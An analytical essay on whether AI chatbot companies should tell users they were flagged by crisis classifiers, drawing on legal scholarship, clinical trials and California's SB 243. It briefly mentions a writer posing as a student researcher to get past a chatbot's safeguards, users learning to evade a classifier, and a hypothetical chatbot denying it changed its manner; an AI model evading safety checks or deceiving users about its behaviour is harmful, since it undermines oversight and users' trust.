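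The fourth step is an independent audit, so that users would know whether to believe the other figures. Douek told Hendrix that outsiders need data and independent verification to assess platforms' claims about their errors when they tighten enforcement. For a crisis classifier, auditors should choose their own sample, include conversations the system did not flag, and compare the published actions with the company's records. Because of the hiding behavior Klonick warns about, they should also choose some samples without telling the company in advance.

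| A flagged user's question | Report that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are there many people like me? | Prevalence |
| How often is a flag on someone like me wrong? | Error rates, by type of use |
| What usually happens next, and does it help? | Outcomes of each action |
| Can I believe these figures? | Independent audit |
| Was I flagged? | None |
| Did someone read my conversation? | None |

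More data doesn't fill in the last two rows. Suppose an audited report shows that the classifier flags 20% of people who write fiction about suicide. The novelist now knows that her chance of being flagged was about one in five. A larger study might revise the figure to 20.3%, but she still wouldn't know whether she was flagged. She could infer that from a published rate only if the rate were close to 0% or 100%.

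### If the detector were perfect

A perfect classifier would flag everyone who is at risk of suicide and nobody else. If the company published this rule and exactly what it does after a flag, users would learn almost nothing new from individual notice. The novelist knows that she is safe, so she could infer that the system hadn't flagged her. The man who believes what he types could infer that it had flagged him, and he could look up what the company does next.

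If the classifier makes mistakes and users keep reasoning in the same way, everyone it wrongly flags will believe they were not flagged, and everyone it misses will believe they were. The number of users who are wrong about their own flag is then the number of false positives plus the number of missed cases. With 90% recall, that is about 200,000 ChatGPT users a week at 99.99% specificity, 919,000 at 99.9% and 8.1 million at 99%. By this measure, the need for individual notice grows with the error rate.

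Notifying flagged users could also inform users the system misses, who are easy to overlook because there seems to be nothing to notify them about. A man in distress might assume that the system has detected this and that someone will respond. If the company reliably notified everyone it flagged, he could tell from the lack of a notice that it hadn't flagged him.

The argument depends on users being able to predict the flag, and even an inaccurate flag can be predictable. A program that shows a helpline number to everyone who types the word "suicide" detects risk poorly, but anyone who knows the rule can tell when it applies. A perfect detector of mania could still surprise a user who doesn't realize he is manic. If reviewers read only some of the flagged conversations and decide case by case whether to alert someone, even a user who is certain he was flagged can't infer what happened next.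 A company could reduce this uncertainty by publishing more precise rules, but those rules would also make the classifier easier to evade.

The thought experiment also complicates the argument from cost. A less accurate classifier would generate more wrong notices, which would make notifying people cost more, but it would also leave more people with a false belief about their own flag. A company can't cite its high error rate as a reason for silence without admitting that many of its users are mistaken about what it has done. It can avoid this by making fewer errors, or by doing so little with a flag that the mistake doesn't matter.

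## The argument that each flagged user should be told

A user who is mistaken about whether she has been flagged may be no worse off for it, so anyone who thinks the company should tell her has to explain why she should know. There are four main answers, and someone can reject any one of them and still accept the rest. The first is that the company owes her the truth about what it has concluded about her state of mind. The second is that she can decide what to write if she knows who might read it. The third is that she can point out mistakes nobody else is in a position to see. The fourth is that her corrections add to the error data that public reporting depends on.

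Legal scholars developed much of this reasoning for decisions such as ending a person's welfare benefits or refusing a loan. Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, sorts concerns about automated decisions into three groups. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, dignitary concerns are about people's dignity and autonomy, and justificatory concerns are about whether the system's reasoning is legitimate. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns. She also wants systemic oversight, and expects that it will sometimes complement individual rights and sometimes be in tension with them.

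Douek argues for looking at the whole system mostly because of what that would achieve. A reader could accept all of her argument and still think the company should tell the novelist about the flag.

### Respect

When a company infers that a user may be suicidal or losing touch with reality, it is making a claim about her mind. If it treats her differently as a result, it is acting on a belief about her that she doesn't know it holds. People who run their own lives are entitled to know about such beliefs when others act on them. The company therefore owes her an explanation of what it inferred, as well as any help it offers.

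This argument applies even when the flag is correct, so the man who believes what he types has as strong a claim to be told about his flag as the novelist does.

Secrecy can also turn help into manipulation. Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance*, a page of extracts from Kaminski's article, warns that people who don't know how or why a system is targeting them can be manipulated into choices that aren't their own. The novelist who mistakes a safety measure for literary advice, and so writes a more hopeful scene, is a mild example.

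One objection is that good listeners adapt to people's moods all the time. A friend who notices that you sound low may speak more gently without telling you that he thinks you are sad. A chatbot that announced every such adjustment would be tiresome to talk to.

This is right about tone. But if your friend slipped out to phone your mother, or wrote "possibly suicidal" in a notebook that he checks before every visit, you would expect him to tell you, because his guess would now have effects that you can't see. You can also ask a friend why he is being so careful, and he will know. If a separate classifier raised the flag and the chatbot has no access to it, the chatbot may be unable to answer that question.

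Some philosophers would reject the argument altogether. *Agents of Our Interests* (Reeves, 2025) describes a currently popular view that procedural rights in law are only a means of protecting other interests. If that is true of notice too, and telling the novelist would change nothing else for her, the company does her no wrong by keeping quiet. This view is hard to argue against. Many people would feel wronged if they learned that a company had labelled them suicidal for ten years, even if the label had affected nothing, but an instrumentalist can reply that the discovery hurt them. The other three arguments don't depend on who is right about this, because they are all about what notice achieves.

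Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to have a human decide and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The novelist could accept this and still ask to be told, since a machine can send a notice. A classifier that is accurate overall can still perform badly for her. In the earlier example, 68% of all flags were correct, but only 0.3% of the flags on fiction writers were. Even if the company owes her only an accurate classifier, she can't find out whether it is accurate for her unless she hears about her flags.

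### Self-protection

People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a stranger or a brother. They have a legitimate interest in choosing who hears those things, and they can't choose without knowing who might. So if a reviewer may read a conversation, or the company may alert someone about it, the company should tell the user beforehand.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme already does some of this. ChatGPT first warns the user that the company may notify the contact, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm*. SecurityBrief Asia adds that ChatGPT prompts the user to consider contacting that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. Any alert that follows says only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and includes no chat details. OpenAI lets users change or remove the contact at any time. If the man nominated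 his partner in the spring and they have since separated badly, the warning gives him a chance to phone his brother, or to change the contact if there is time, before the alert goes out.

If flagged users are told, some will reword their messages to avoid detection. A man who fears an alert may stop mentioning his plan, and the system then can't detect that he is at risk when he most needs help. If he gets a notice after every flag, he can also learn by trial and error what the classifier misses. This is a serious problem for an argument based on letting people choose what they reveal, because some of them will choose to reveal nothing.

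A notice can reduce the risk of evasion by describing the consequences of a flag without describing what triggered it. Withholding notice doesn't prevent evasion either, since the writer who posed as a student researcher got past a chatbot's safeguards without learning how from a notice. When people know that a system flags users secretly, even those it has never flagged may censor themselves, as critics of Samaritans Radar warned.

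That still leaves a trade-off, which depends largely on what the company gains from the user's ignorance. Few people would object if he keeps talking and the chatbot shows him a helpline number. But if he keeps talking because he thinks nobody will read his messages, and a stranger then reads them, the company has obtained messages he might not have agreed to share. Some people would accept even that to save a life, but they should want evidence that not telling users does save lives.

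### Correction

Whether a flag is right often depends on facts outside the text, which the user usually knows and the company usually doesn't. She can't supply them if she doesn't know she was flagged, so a company that wants its flags to be right has a reason to tell her.

A human can see that a fact matters even if nobody told the machine to consider it. The extracts on Wikibase Personal data give the example of a driver who is speeding because he is on the way to the hospital. The equivalent in crisis detection is a user who was flagged for a passage from a novel they are writing.

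The user also needs a reason for the flag. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a study of automated decisions by American government agencies, gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law would count her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, but the state's software decides that she isn't. Her caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister. The programmers, who changed more than 900 rules while writing the software, may have encoded the law wrongly. Or the result may depend on whether the caseworker entered her as a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. She can't tell what to dispute from the decision alone.

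Citron says that adequate notice tells people what the issues are, what the evidence is and how the agency decides. She wants automated systems to keep audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision. This is harder for a crisis classifier that turns text into a single score, because the company could record the passage, the score and the threshold, but there may be no rule to record. Showing the novelist the passage might be enough, because she could explain that the words are her narrator's.

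In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, such as those about loans and university admissions, in addition to the systemic regulation that recent American proposals largely focus on. They classify such rights by whether they rely on fixed rules or flexible standards, and by whether they emphasize procedure or give people substantive protections. For a crisis flag, a procedural rule might require a second look within seven days, while a procedural standard might require "fair consideration". A substantive right might forbid the company to store a flag on fiction. A user couldn't invoke any of these rights if she didn't know she had been flagged.

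A flag is a guess, but the company makes a decision when it sets a threshold and changes the service for everyone above it. People can also forget that a computer's output is uncertain. Citron describes a tendency among hearing officers to presume that computer systems are infallible, and a reviewer who opens a conversation marked "suicide risk" may have the same tendency. The objection that nobody needs a right to contest a guess holds if the company discards the score without acting on it, because there is then nothing to correct.

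Users may also dispute a flag that is correct. Suppose that a company notifies 1,000 flagged people, of whom 570 are real cases. Half of the other 430 dispute the flag, and so do a tenth of the real cases, out of shame or fear. (The dispute rates are invented.) The company receives 272 disputes, 57 of them from real cases, so a dispute lowers the probability that someone is a real case from 57% to 21%. The company would then have good reason to reconsider alerting a relative, but it should still offer the helpline number, because about one in five of the people who dispute the flag are real cases.

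### Feedback

If one person's dispute leads the company to fix a fault in the classifier, the fix helps everyone else the fault would have affected, including people who never complain. Disputes are also one source of the error rates that good public reporting requires.

Citron makes an economic version of this point. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest and the likely benefit of extra safeguards against their cost to the government. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Court refused full hearings to nine students facing temporary suspensions. Nine hearings would have been cheap, but schools would also have had to pay for a hearing in every future suspension. Citron argues that software is different because, although finding a fault may be expensive, future cases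 benefit at almost no extra cost once programmers have fixed it. A court that looks at one case will therefore count the whole cost and only a tiny part of the benefit.

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags people who paste in opera librettos for translation, and that they account for one in 5,000 of the 1.88 million weekly flags in the earlier example, or about 376 people a week. If finding and fixing the fault costs $50,000 (an invented figure), that is far too much to spend for one such user, but it comes to about $2.60 for each flag prevented in the first year.

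Citron's example was a system of written rules, in which a programmer can often find the faulty rule and change it. A crisis classifier learns from examples, so retraining it to ignore librettos may also make it miss some people in crisis who quote them. Retraining has a real benefit, but the company has to test for new errors before counting it.

A random sample still gives a more accurate estimate of the overall error rate than complaints do. In the example of 272 disputes, a company that counted each dispute as a false flag would report an error rate of 27%, when the true rate was 43%.

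But random sampling is poor at finding unusual errors. A sample of 1,000 flags has an 18% chance of including any of the opera translators. If the company notifies everyone it flags and 5% of the translators object, it receives about 19 complaints a week about the same problem. A company that wants a reliable estimate of its error rate and an explanation of its errors needs to sample flags and also notify every flagged user.

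Notice can also help people outside the company. Kaminski's article is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which she thinks provides little accountability to the public. According to the extracts, individual rights may have to fill some of that gap. Journalists and advocacy groups would combine what individuals learn into an account of the whole system, a process the extracts describe as costly and slow. Something like this happened in September 2025, when ChatGPT users compared rerouted replies and OpenAI then confirmed the routing. The users could make the comparison only because the model's name was visible in technical data, and they might have had nothing to compare if the company had instead put a secret label on their accounts.

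### Where the duty begins

A company can respond to a flag in different ways, from giving the user a softer reply to messaging the user's mother. The four arguments don't apply equally to all of these responses.

| What the company does | Arguments that apply | What it should tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a gentler tone | Respect, weakly | An honest answer if she asks |
| Changes the model | Respect, correction and feedback | A label on the reply |
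| Stores a label about her | All four, especially correction | What it recorded, why and for how long |
| Lets a person read the chat | All four, especially self-protection | That someone may read it, before they do |
| Alerts a relative | All four | Who will hear and what they will learn, normally before the alert |

A flagged user can notice the chatbot's gentler tone and tell it to stop being so cautious with her, so the company doesn't need to announce the change. But the company shouldn't have the chatbot deny the reason if she asks.

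A company's duty to tell flagged users what it has done, without being asked, begins when it switches them to another model, because they may not be able to see the change. The duty is light if the switch lasts for one message. The best argument for telling users may be that they can give feedback. If OpenAI had labelled its safety routing, users could have quickly reported that it was reacting to affectionate messages as well as distress.

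A stored label lasts longer than the conversation that produced it. If the man recovers by the summer, he knows that the label is out of date, but the company may not. An alert to his brother is more serious, but he will probably learn of it when his brother phones, whereas he may never learn of the label. Notice can therefore matter a great deal even when the company's action is fairly mild.

With a human reader, timing matters most. The novelist can correct the reader's conclusion afterwards, but she can't take back what he read.

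OpenAI's procedure suggests that notifying users before an alert often doesn't delay urgent action, although delay is the usual objection to such notice. The automatic warning comes before the human review and takes no time away from it. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the company aims to finish the human review of each alert in under an hour.

Warning a person may sometimes be dangerous, for example because the person would cut off contact. Citron accepts a similar exception for the United States' "No Fly" list, where national security may outweigh a person's right to advance notice, but she wants courts to insist on strict compliance in nearly all other cases. An exception for dangerous warnings would justify delaying notice, but not withholding it forever.

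### Why notice needs statistics

Suppose a company tells a man that its system has flagged him for possible mania. He has slept four hours a night for a week and feels wonderful. If 0.07% of users show these signs in a given week and the classifier has 90% recall, the probability that his flag is correct is about 6% at 99% specificity, 39% at 99.9% and 86% at 99.99%. The notice would be the same in each case. Mania can also make people believe that nothing is wrong, so he can't rely on how he feels. Without a published precision, he doesn't know whether to ignore the notice or call a doctor.

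The novelist knows that she isn't suicidal, but knowing the system's precision helps her interpret the notice. If she reads in it that fewer than one in a hundred flags on fiction are right, she can treat hers as a common mistake. Without that figure, she may wonder what the system detected in her writing.

A relative who receives an alert also needs to know how often alerts are correct. OpenAI warns that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", which is honest but vague. A sister should check in even if only one alert in ten is correct, but she might begin the conversation differently than if nine in ten were.

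Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, describe individual rights as making a system understandable to the person who invokes them, and systemic tools as bringing in expertise and oversight. In crisis detection, the message to a flagged user depends on the systemic work, because only a study of many flags can establish how much a single flag means.

The figure also has to suit the person reading it. *Challenging the Machine*, a Stanford page about government AI, says that the opportunity to challenge a decision should fit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people concerned. Someone in distress may learn little from "39% precision". He might also notice only that most such flags are wrong and ignore a warning he needed. The company could tell him that about one user in 1,400 shows these signs in a given week, but that among people with a flag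 like his, about two in five do.

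## Whether being told helps or harms

No published study appears to have tested what happens when a chatbot tells users that it flagged them as possibly in crisis, so the evidence is indirect. A notice raises the subject of suicide, tells the user how the system classified her, and reveals that the system checks what she writes. Researchers have studied each of these separately, mostly outside chatbots.

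### The closest trial

The closest thing to a test took place in 2017 on Koko, an online service where users help each other manage negative emotions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used classifiers to scan new posts, and human moderators decided the less certain cases. Of the 29,304 people who posted, 1,580 wrote something the system classed as a crisis. A bot messaged them immediately, asked what was troubling them, and let them answer that they weren't in crisis.

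Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. The bot also asked a random half how likely they were to use the list, and those who said "not likely" could pick a worry from a menu and read a short reply. For example, people who feared that a helpline would send the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. At a follow-up about 11 hours later, people in this half were 23% more likely than the others to say they had used a crisis service. Only 41% of the 1,580 people answered the follow-up, so the true effect could be different.

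Because the bot messaged both halves of the trial, the results can't show whether telling people about a flag helps, but they are more useful as evidence of how people respond. In reply to the bot, 281 people said the system was wrong about them and 264 said they had been writing about someone else. The classifiers' earlier test results implied that only about 150 of the flags would be false, so some of the 281 were probably in crisis and unwilling to admit it. Among those who answered the follow-up, 41% of the people who had called the flag a mistake said they had since used a crisis service, which someone flagged for writing fiction, for example, would have little reason to do.

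### Asking about suicide

Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation*, reviewed 13 papers on adolescents and adults, in both general and high-risk groups, and found no support for the fear that asking a patient about suicide might plant the idea. Many doctors have had this fear. In a survey the review cites, a third of 103 English general practitioners believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled the results of 13 articles that had followed people over time and also found no significant harm.

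These results don't rule out a small effect. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomized trial in London, tested screening questions on primary care patients with signs of depression. According to a summary by Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other later said they had felt life was not worth living, which was not a significant difference. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in suicidal thoughts, so it could easily have missed an increase of 10% or 20%.

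Still, this is good evidence for letting a chatbot ask the novelist whether her chapter is about her. It applies less well to a notice that a system has flagged her as at risk. Someone who asks "Are you thinking about suicide?" leaves the answer to her, but the notice gives her an answer reached without her, and she may start to wonder what it was based on. The people in these studies had also agreed to take part in research, while a chatbot user may have asked only for help with a paragraph.

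### Telling people a result

The German DISCOVER trial came closer to testing the effect of a label. It enrolled adults who had scored at least 10 out of 27 on an online depression questionnaire and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year. One group got no result. A second got a standard message that they had "significant depressive symptoms", with advice to see a health professional and information about treatment. A third got a tailored message, which also listed symptoms they had reported and asked whether they thought these were signs of depression.

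*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025) compares outcomes for the 948 people who followed the protocol and answered at least one follow-up.

| Message | Suicidal thoughts had worsened after one month |
|---|---|
| No result | 6.4% |
| Standard | 12.3% |
| Tailored | 8.1% |

For every 17 people who received the standard message, one more worsened than among those who got no result (P = .01). The tailored message made no significant difference, and after six months the standard message didn't either.

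The result for the standard message may be due to chance. The researchers compared two kinds of feedback with no feedback on eight measures, which made 16 comparisons. If feedback had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 15%. "Worsened" meant a rise of only one point on a single question scored from 0 to 3. But suicidal thoughts are the outcome that matters most for a crisis notice, and the researchers say they can't rule out a harmful effect.

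The evidence of a benefit is no stronger. Neither DISCOVER nor an earlier trial found that feedback got more people into treatment or reduced their depression. A company therefore can't assume that a label helps users just because it comes with useful links.

DISCOVER may underestimate the shock of a chatbot notice, because its participants had chosen to answer questions about their well-being and knew some of them would get feedback. But it may overestimate the harm to people like the novelist, who could dismiss the flag as a mistake. The lower figure for the tailored message suggests it could be safer to show people the basis for a label and ask what they make of it, though the gap between the two messages is small enough to be chance.

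### Risk scores in health care

Some health systems use patients' records to estimate who may attempt suicide, which raises a similar question about whether to tell those patients. Yarborough and Stumbo ran focus groups with 23 patients and relatives and surveyed 1,357 people for *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models*. A later paper by Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (2022), reports that the patients supported the models in principle but wanted only clinicians they trusted to see the results. They worried that conversations about risk could cause anxiety, stigma and strain with their clinician. The paper also cites a study in which 102 psychiatric inpatients read three hypothetical scripts for introducing such a program, and negative reactions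 were rare.

Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 62 patients in three American health systems. Two thirds reacted positively to the models, and 50 found it acceptable for staff to contact patients at risk. Thirteen raised, unprompted, the fear that such contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared coercion, and only one person raised both fears. One patient said the first thing that came to mind was "what are you going to do to me?"

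Two of the health systems were already testing a model. A high score prompted a clinician or case manager to ask the patient about suicide, but by design the staff did not mention the model. Most of the patients who remembered these conversations found them acceptable, and none reported that their suicidal thoughts had got worse. Yarborough and colleagues take this as reassuring, and it is reassuring about asking patients about suicide. It isn't evidence about how patients respond to being told that a model flagged them, because most of these patients didn't know that it had.

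The largest program of this kind is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs for the 0.1% of its patients with the highest estimated suicide risk. Clinicians contact these veterans and review their care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) covered 173,313 people before and after the program began. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) summarizes that evaluation as finding a fall in nonfatal suicide attempts but no link with deaths by suicide.

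This evidence is encouraging for flags that lead to human help. It doesn't show the effect of telling people they were flagged, because the program changed the veterans' care at the same time. Most chatbot flags also don't bring a clinician. An honest label would be hard to word, too. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* puts the model's precision for suicide deaths at 0.05%, or one in 2,000 flags. A veteran told only that he was in the highest risk group would probably assume his risk was much higher than that.

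### Whether people stop disclosing

Notifying users also tells them they are being monitored, and people hide suicidal thoughts when they fear the consequences. *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) measured this in 789 members of the US National Guard, who each answered two sets of questions. They knew that their answers to one set could lead to a referral to military mental health staff and that those staff would not see their answers to the other. Current suicidal thoughts were reported by 9.4% on the private questions and 6.0% on the questions that could lead to a referral.

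Those percentages come to about 74 and 47 people. About 45 reported suicidal thoughts only in private, while about 18 did so only where it could lead to a referral. Some of the 18 may have wanted help, or people may answer inconsistently. The questions also came in a fixed order, which could explain part of the difference.

If a warning about monitoring reduced disclosure to chatbots by the same proportion, a classifier with 90% recall would find only about 57% of people in crisis. The reduction might be smaller for ChatGPT users, since soldiers have careers to protect, but other people hold back too. In *Non disclosing youth*, a survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy, 39% had never told their clinician about suicidal thoughts, most often because they feared it wouldn't stay confidential.

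A company that doesn't tell users about alerts avoids this problem only until they find out. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* reports that the barrier to disclosure adolescents mentioned most was fear that a health care provider would tell a parent. Those whose provider had broken confidentiality without involving them in the decision were less likely to expect to disclose again. The study can't prove the breach was the cause, because teenagers in more difficult families may have had both more breaches and more reason to keep quiet.

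*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recently had mental health problems. They turned to AI mostly because they feared burdening loved ones, being judged or setting off consequences they couldn't control, and less often because they couldn't get care. A company that secretly passes users' words to a reviewer exposes them to the kind of consequence they were trying to avoid.

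The evidence on disclosure counts mainly against the consequences of monitoring, and much less against telling users about a flag that leads only to a helpline number. When a flag can lead to human review or an alert, a company has to weigh how many people it would fail to detect if it gave notice against how many would stop confiding in the chatbot after discovering what it does, and nobody has measured either number.

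### Repeated prompts and honest labels

A company that sent a notice after every flag would soon repeat itself, and chatbots already vary widely in how much they repeat a recommendation to seek help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

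Every chatbot recommended help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals by the user, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Repeating the recommendation more did not mean paying more attention to the user, since Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues consider this contrary to suicide prevention training, which aims to connect people with other help.

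The study involved no human users, so it can't show whether persistence helps or irritates them. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2%) included a question about what was stopping them. On Koko, that question led to more use of crisis services. So a second notice that included a question about why the man hadn't called might help him more than one that repeated the phone number.

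In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot was less persuasive to participants who had been told beforehand that it would try to persuade them. A chatbot that admitted that a safety system had prompted its advice might likewise be less able to persuade a flagged user to call a helpline. This would be a drawback of honesty, though the people surveyed in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* said they preferred honesty from a chatbot to warmth.

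Notices may also affect people who don't receive one. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warned people about risky chatbot replies. The warnings made users examine particular replies more closely but barely changed their overall trust in chatbots. Trust rose for five of the 45 people who answered a follow-up, and four of those five mentioned the extension's reassurance or that it hadn't flagged a reply. Someone in crisis whom the classifier missed might likewise take the absence of a notice as a sign that they are fine, rather than conclude, as one might hope, that the system had overlooked them.

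### Psychosis and mania

None of these studies tested how a notice affects people with psychosis or mania, for whom it may be most dangerous. DISCOVER was about depression, and Koko's users mainly reported suicidal thoughts, self-injury, eating disorders and abuse. One health system did include people with serious mental illness, but it was one of the two that tested a risk model without telling patients. There also seems to be no published clinical guidance on whether a chatbot should tell people that it has flagged them for psychosis or mania, so what follows is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

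Some people with psychosis have persecutory delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that others are watching them or mean them harm. If such a person reads that an automated system has flagged his conversation, the message confirms part of his belief, because a system is in fact checking what he writes. Assuring him that the system exists to protect him may not help, since he has no reason to trust whoever wrote the assurance.

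Hiding the flag has a similar danger. Suppose the chatbot's manner changes overnight, the user asks why, and the chatbot denies that anything has changed. If he later reads about safety routing, he will learn that a company really did alter his conversations because of what it inferred about his mind. That is worse than an ordinary notice because he now has proof of concealment as well as monitoring.

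A notice reaches everyone the system flags, but only some of them would discover a hidden change. If one in ten discovers it, hiding the change does more harm overall only if discovering it is more than ten times as likely as a notice to make someone's beliefs worse. Some people will also suspect a hidden change when there hasn't been one, and a company that makes hidden changes can't honestly reassure them.

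Telling a user that he seems manic carries a different risk. If he has slept four hours a night for a week and feels wonderful, he may take the label as an insult or a joke and switch to a chatbot that echoes his excitement. A question about sleep seems less likely to drive him away than a diagnosis from a machine, and it gives him something he can check for himself.

For both conditions, it may be safest to explain the monitoring to all users while they are well, and to ask about sleep, fear or confusion when signs appear, without mentioning a label. Some flagged users would still not know they had been flagged. But users should be told if a person reviews their conversations or a relative is alerted, because discovering this later would give them much better grounds for feeling persecuted than discovering a flag alone.

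### A trial that could answer the question

The best trial would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the question. Participants would be adults whose conversations had triggered a flag for suicide risk. The company would randomly assign them to one of four groups, all of which would see the same helpline number and get replies from the same model.

| | Chatbot doesn't ask about the flag's subject | Chatbot asks whether the user is safe |
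|---|---|---|
| No mention of the flag | Helpline number only | Question |
| User is told about the flag | Notice | Notice and question |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of notice, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the question. The fourth group would show whether a question softens a label, as the tailored message in DISCOVER may have done.

The main outcomes should be suicidal thoughts after a month, the point at which DISCOVER found possible harm, and contact with a helpline, clinician or friend in the first few days. The researchers should also ask about distress, trust and willingness to disclose again. They should report the results separately for people who say their flag was wrong, because a notice that helps the man and troubles the novelist could otherwise appear to have no effect.

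The company couldn't use its own classifier to measure the results. If notified users learned to avoid certain words, flags would fall and the notice would seem to have worked. Researchers would have to contact participants directly and check whether they had noticed the message. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 79% of the people who saw the disclosure about persuasion recalled it, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label reported remembering one about AI.

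Such a trial needn't be enormous. Suppose that 6.4% of users get worse without a notice, as in DISCOVER. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8.1%, the trial would need follow-up answers from about 3,600 people with a notice and 3,600 without. If only 41% answer, as on Koko, the company would have to enroll about 17,600 flagged users. OpenAI's estimate implies about 1.2 million such users a week, so one week would provide enough participants even if only one in 50 users had agreed to take part.

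If 0.1% of flagged users died by suicide within a year (an invented rate), a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to detect a fall of one fifth in that rate, and researchers would have to trace what happened to all of them. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, argues that a study limited to suicidal thoughts may have limited scientific value, while nobody can rule out a participant dying by suicide afterwards. Ethics committees have to weigh the value of a study against that risk. In this case they should also count the risk of carrying on without a trial, since companies already flag people every day without knowing whether not telling them does harm.

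Consent is harder to get than in most trials, because asking a flagged user to join would tell her about the flag. The company could invite users in advance, while they are well, and explain that some participants may later get messages about their safety and others may not. Koko relied on terms and conditions that let it share posts for research, which is a much weaker form of consent than accepting a specific invitation. People in psychologist Ursula Whiteside's peer support groups told her they would like to choose a trusted contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*. The same reasoning supports asking for research consent early.

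An independent board should be able to stop the trial if suicidal thoughts worsen more in one group. Teenagers would need a separate study because it would involve both their assent and a parent's consent. King and Kramer (2008) discuss this difficulty at length in *Intervention Research with Youths at Elevated Risk for Suicide*. People with signs of psychosis or mania would also need a separate study, starting with a few volunteers whose own clinicians can see how they react.

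Every group should get the helpline number, and the company shouldn't randomly assign anyone to have a stranger secretly read their conversations. For human review and alerts, researchers could compare different wordings of the notice, or compare notice given before the review with notice given at the same time, as long as everyone is notified.

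## What the law requires

California, New York and other states require chatbot companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service, and some also require a yearly count of the referrals. In the European Union, data protection law gives people rights over what a company infers about them. None of these laws clearly requires a company to notify every user it flags.

Companies owe some of these duties to the public, such as publishing a protocol or a count, and others to the individual, such as warning her, answering her request or correcting a record.

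### What California will count

California's SB 243 became law in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

It's unclear whether this definition includes ChatGPT. An analysis of the bill prepared for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers market as companions. But Gluck (2026) writes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the definition may cover multipurpose assistants, even if companionship isn't their main function. California has since named a second companion chatbot law after a teenager who used ChatGPT, which suggests legislators read the definition broadly.

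The final text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a company to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

From 1 July 2027, the company must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must describe the company's protocols and give one number, the count of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year.

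That number is a count of referrals, so readers can't tell from it how many people received them. A thousand referrals could mean a thousand people who each saw a hotline number once, or ten people who each saw it a hundred times. Nepal and colleagues tested chatbots that differed widely in how often they repeated a referral. If every repetition counts, the same user could add about eleven to one company's total and one to another's.

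The count also doesn't show how many referrals were mistakes. In the earlier example of 800 million weekly users and a classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, the company would report about 98 million referrals a year if every flagged user got one referral a week. If it improved specificity to 99.99%, the total would fall to about 60 million, even though the same number of people in crisis would get referrals. A reader could wrongly conclude that users' mental health had improved or that the company had started to neglect them.

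A company can't add error rates to its report, because the law limits the report to the listed items, but it could publish those rates elsewhere. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require the company to report what those methods find.

An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits with published summaries. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a group of child psychiatrists supported the bill, and trade organizations including TechNet opposed it. Legislators later replaced the two counts with the number of referrals and dropped the audits.

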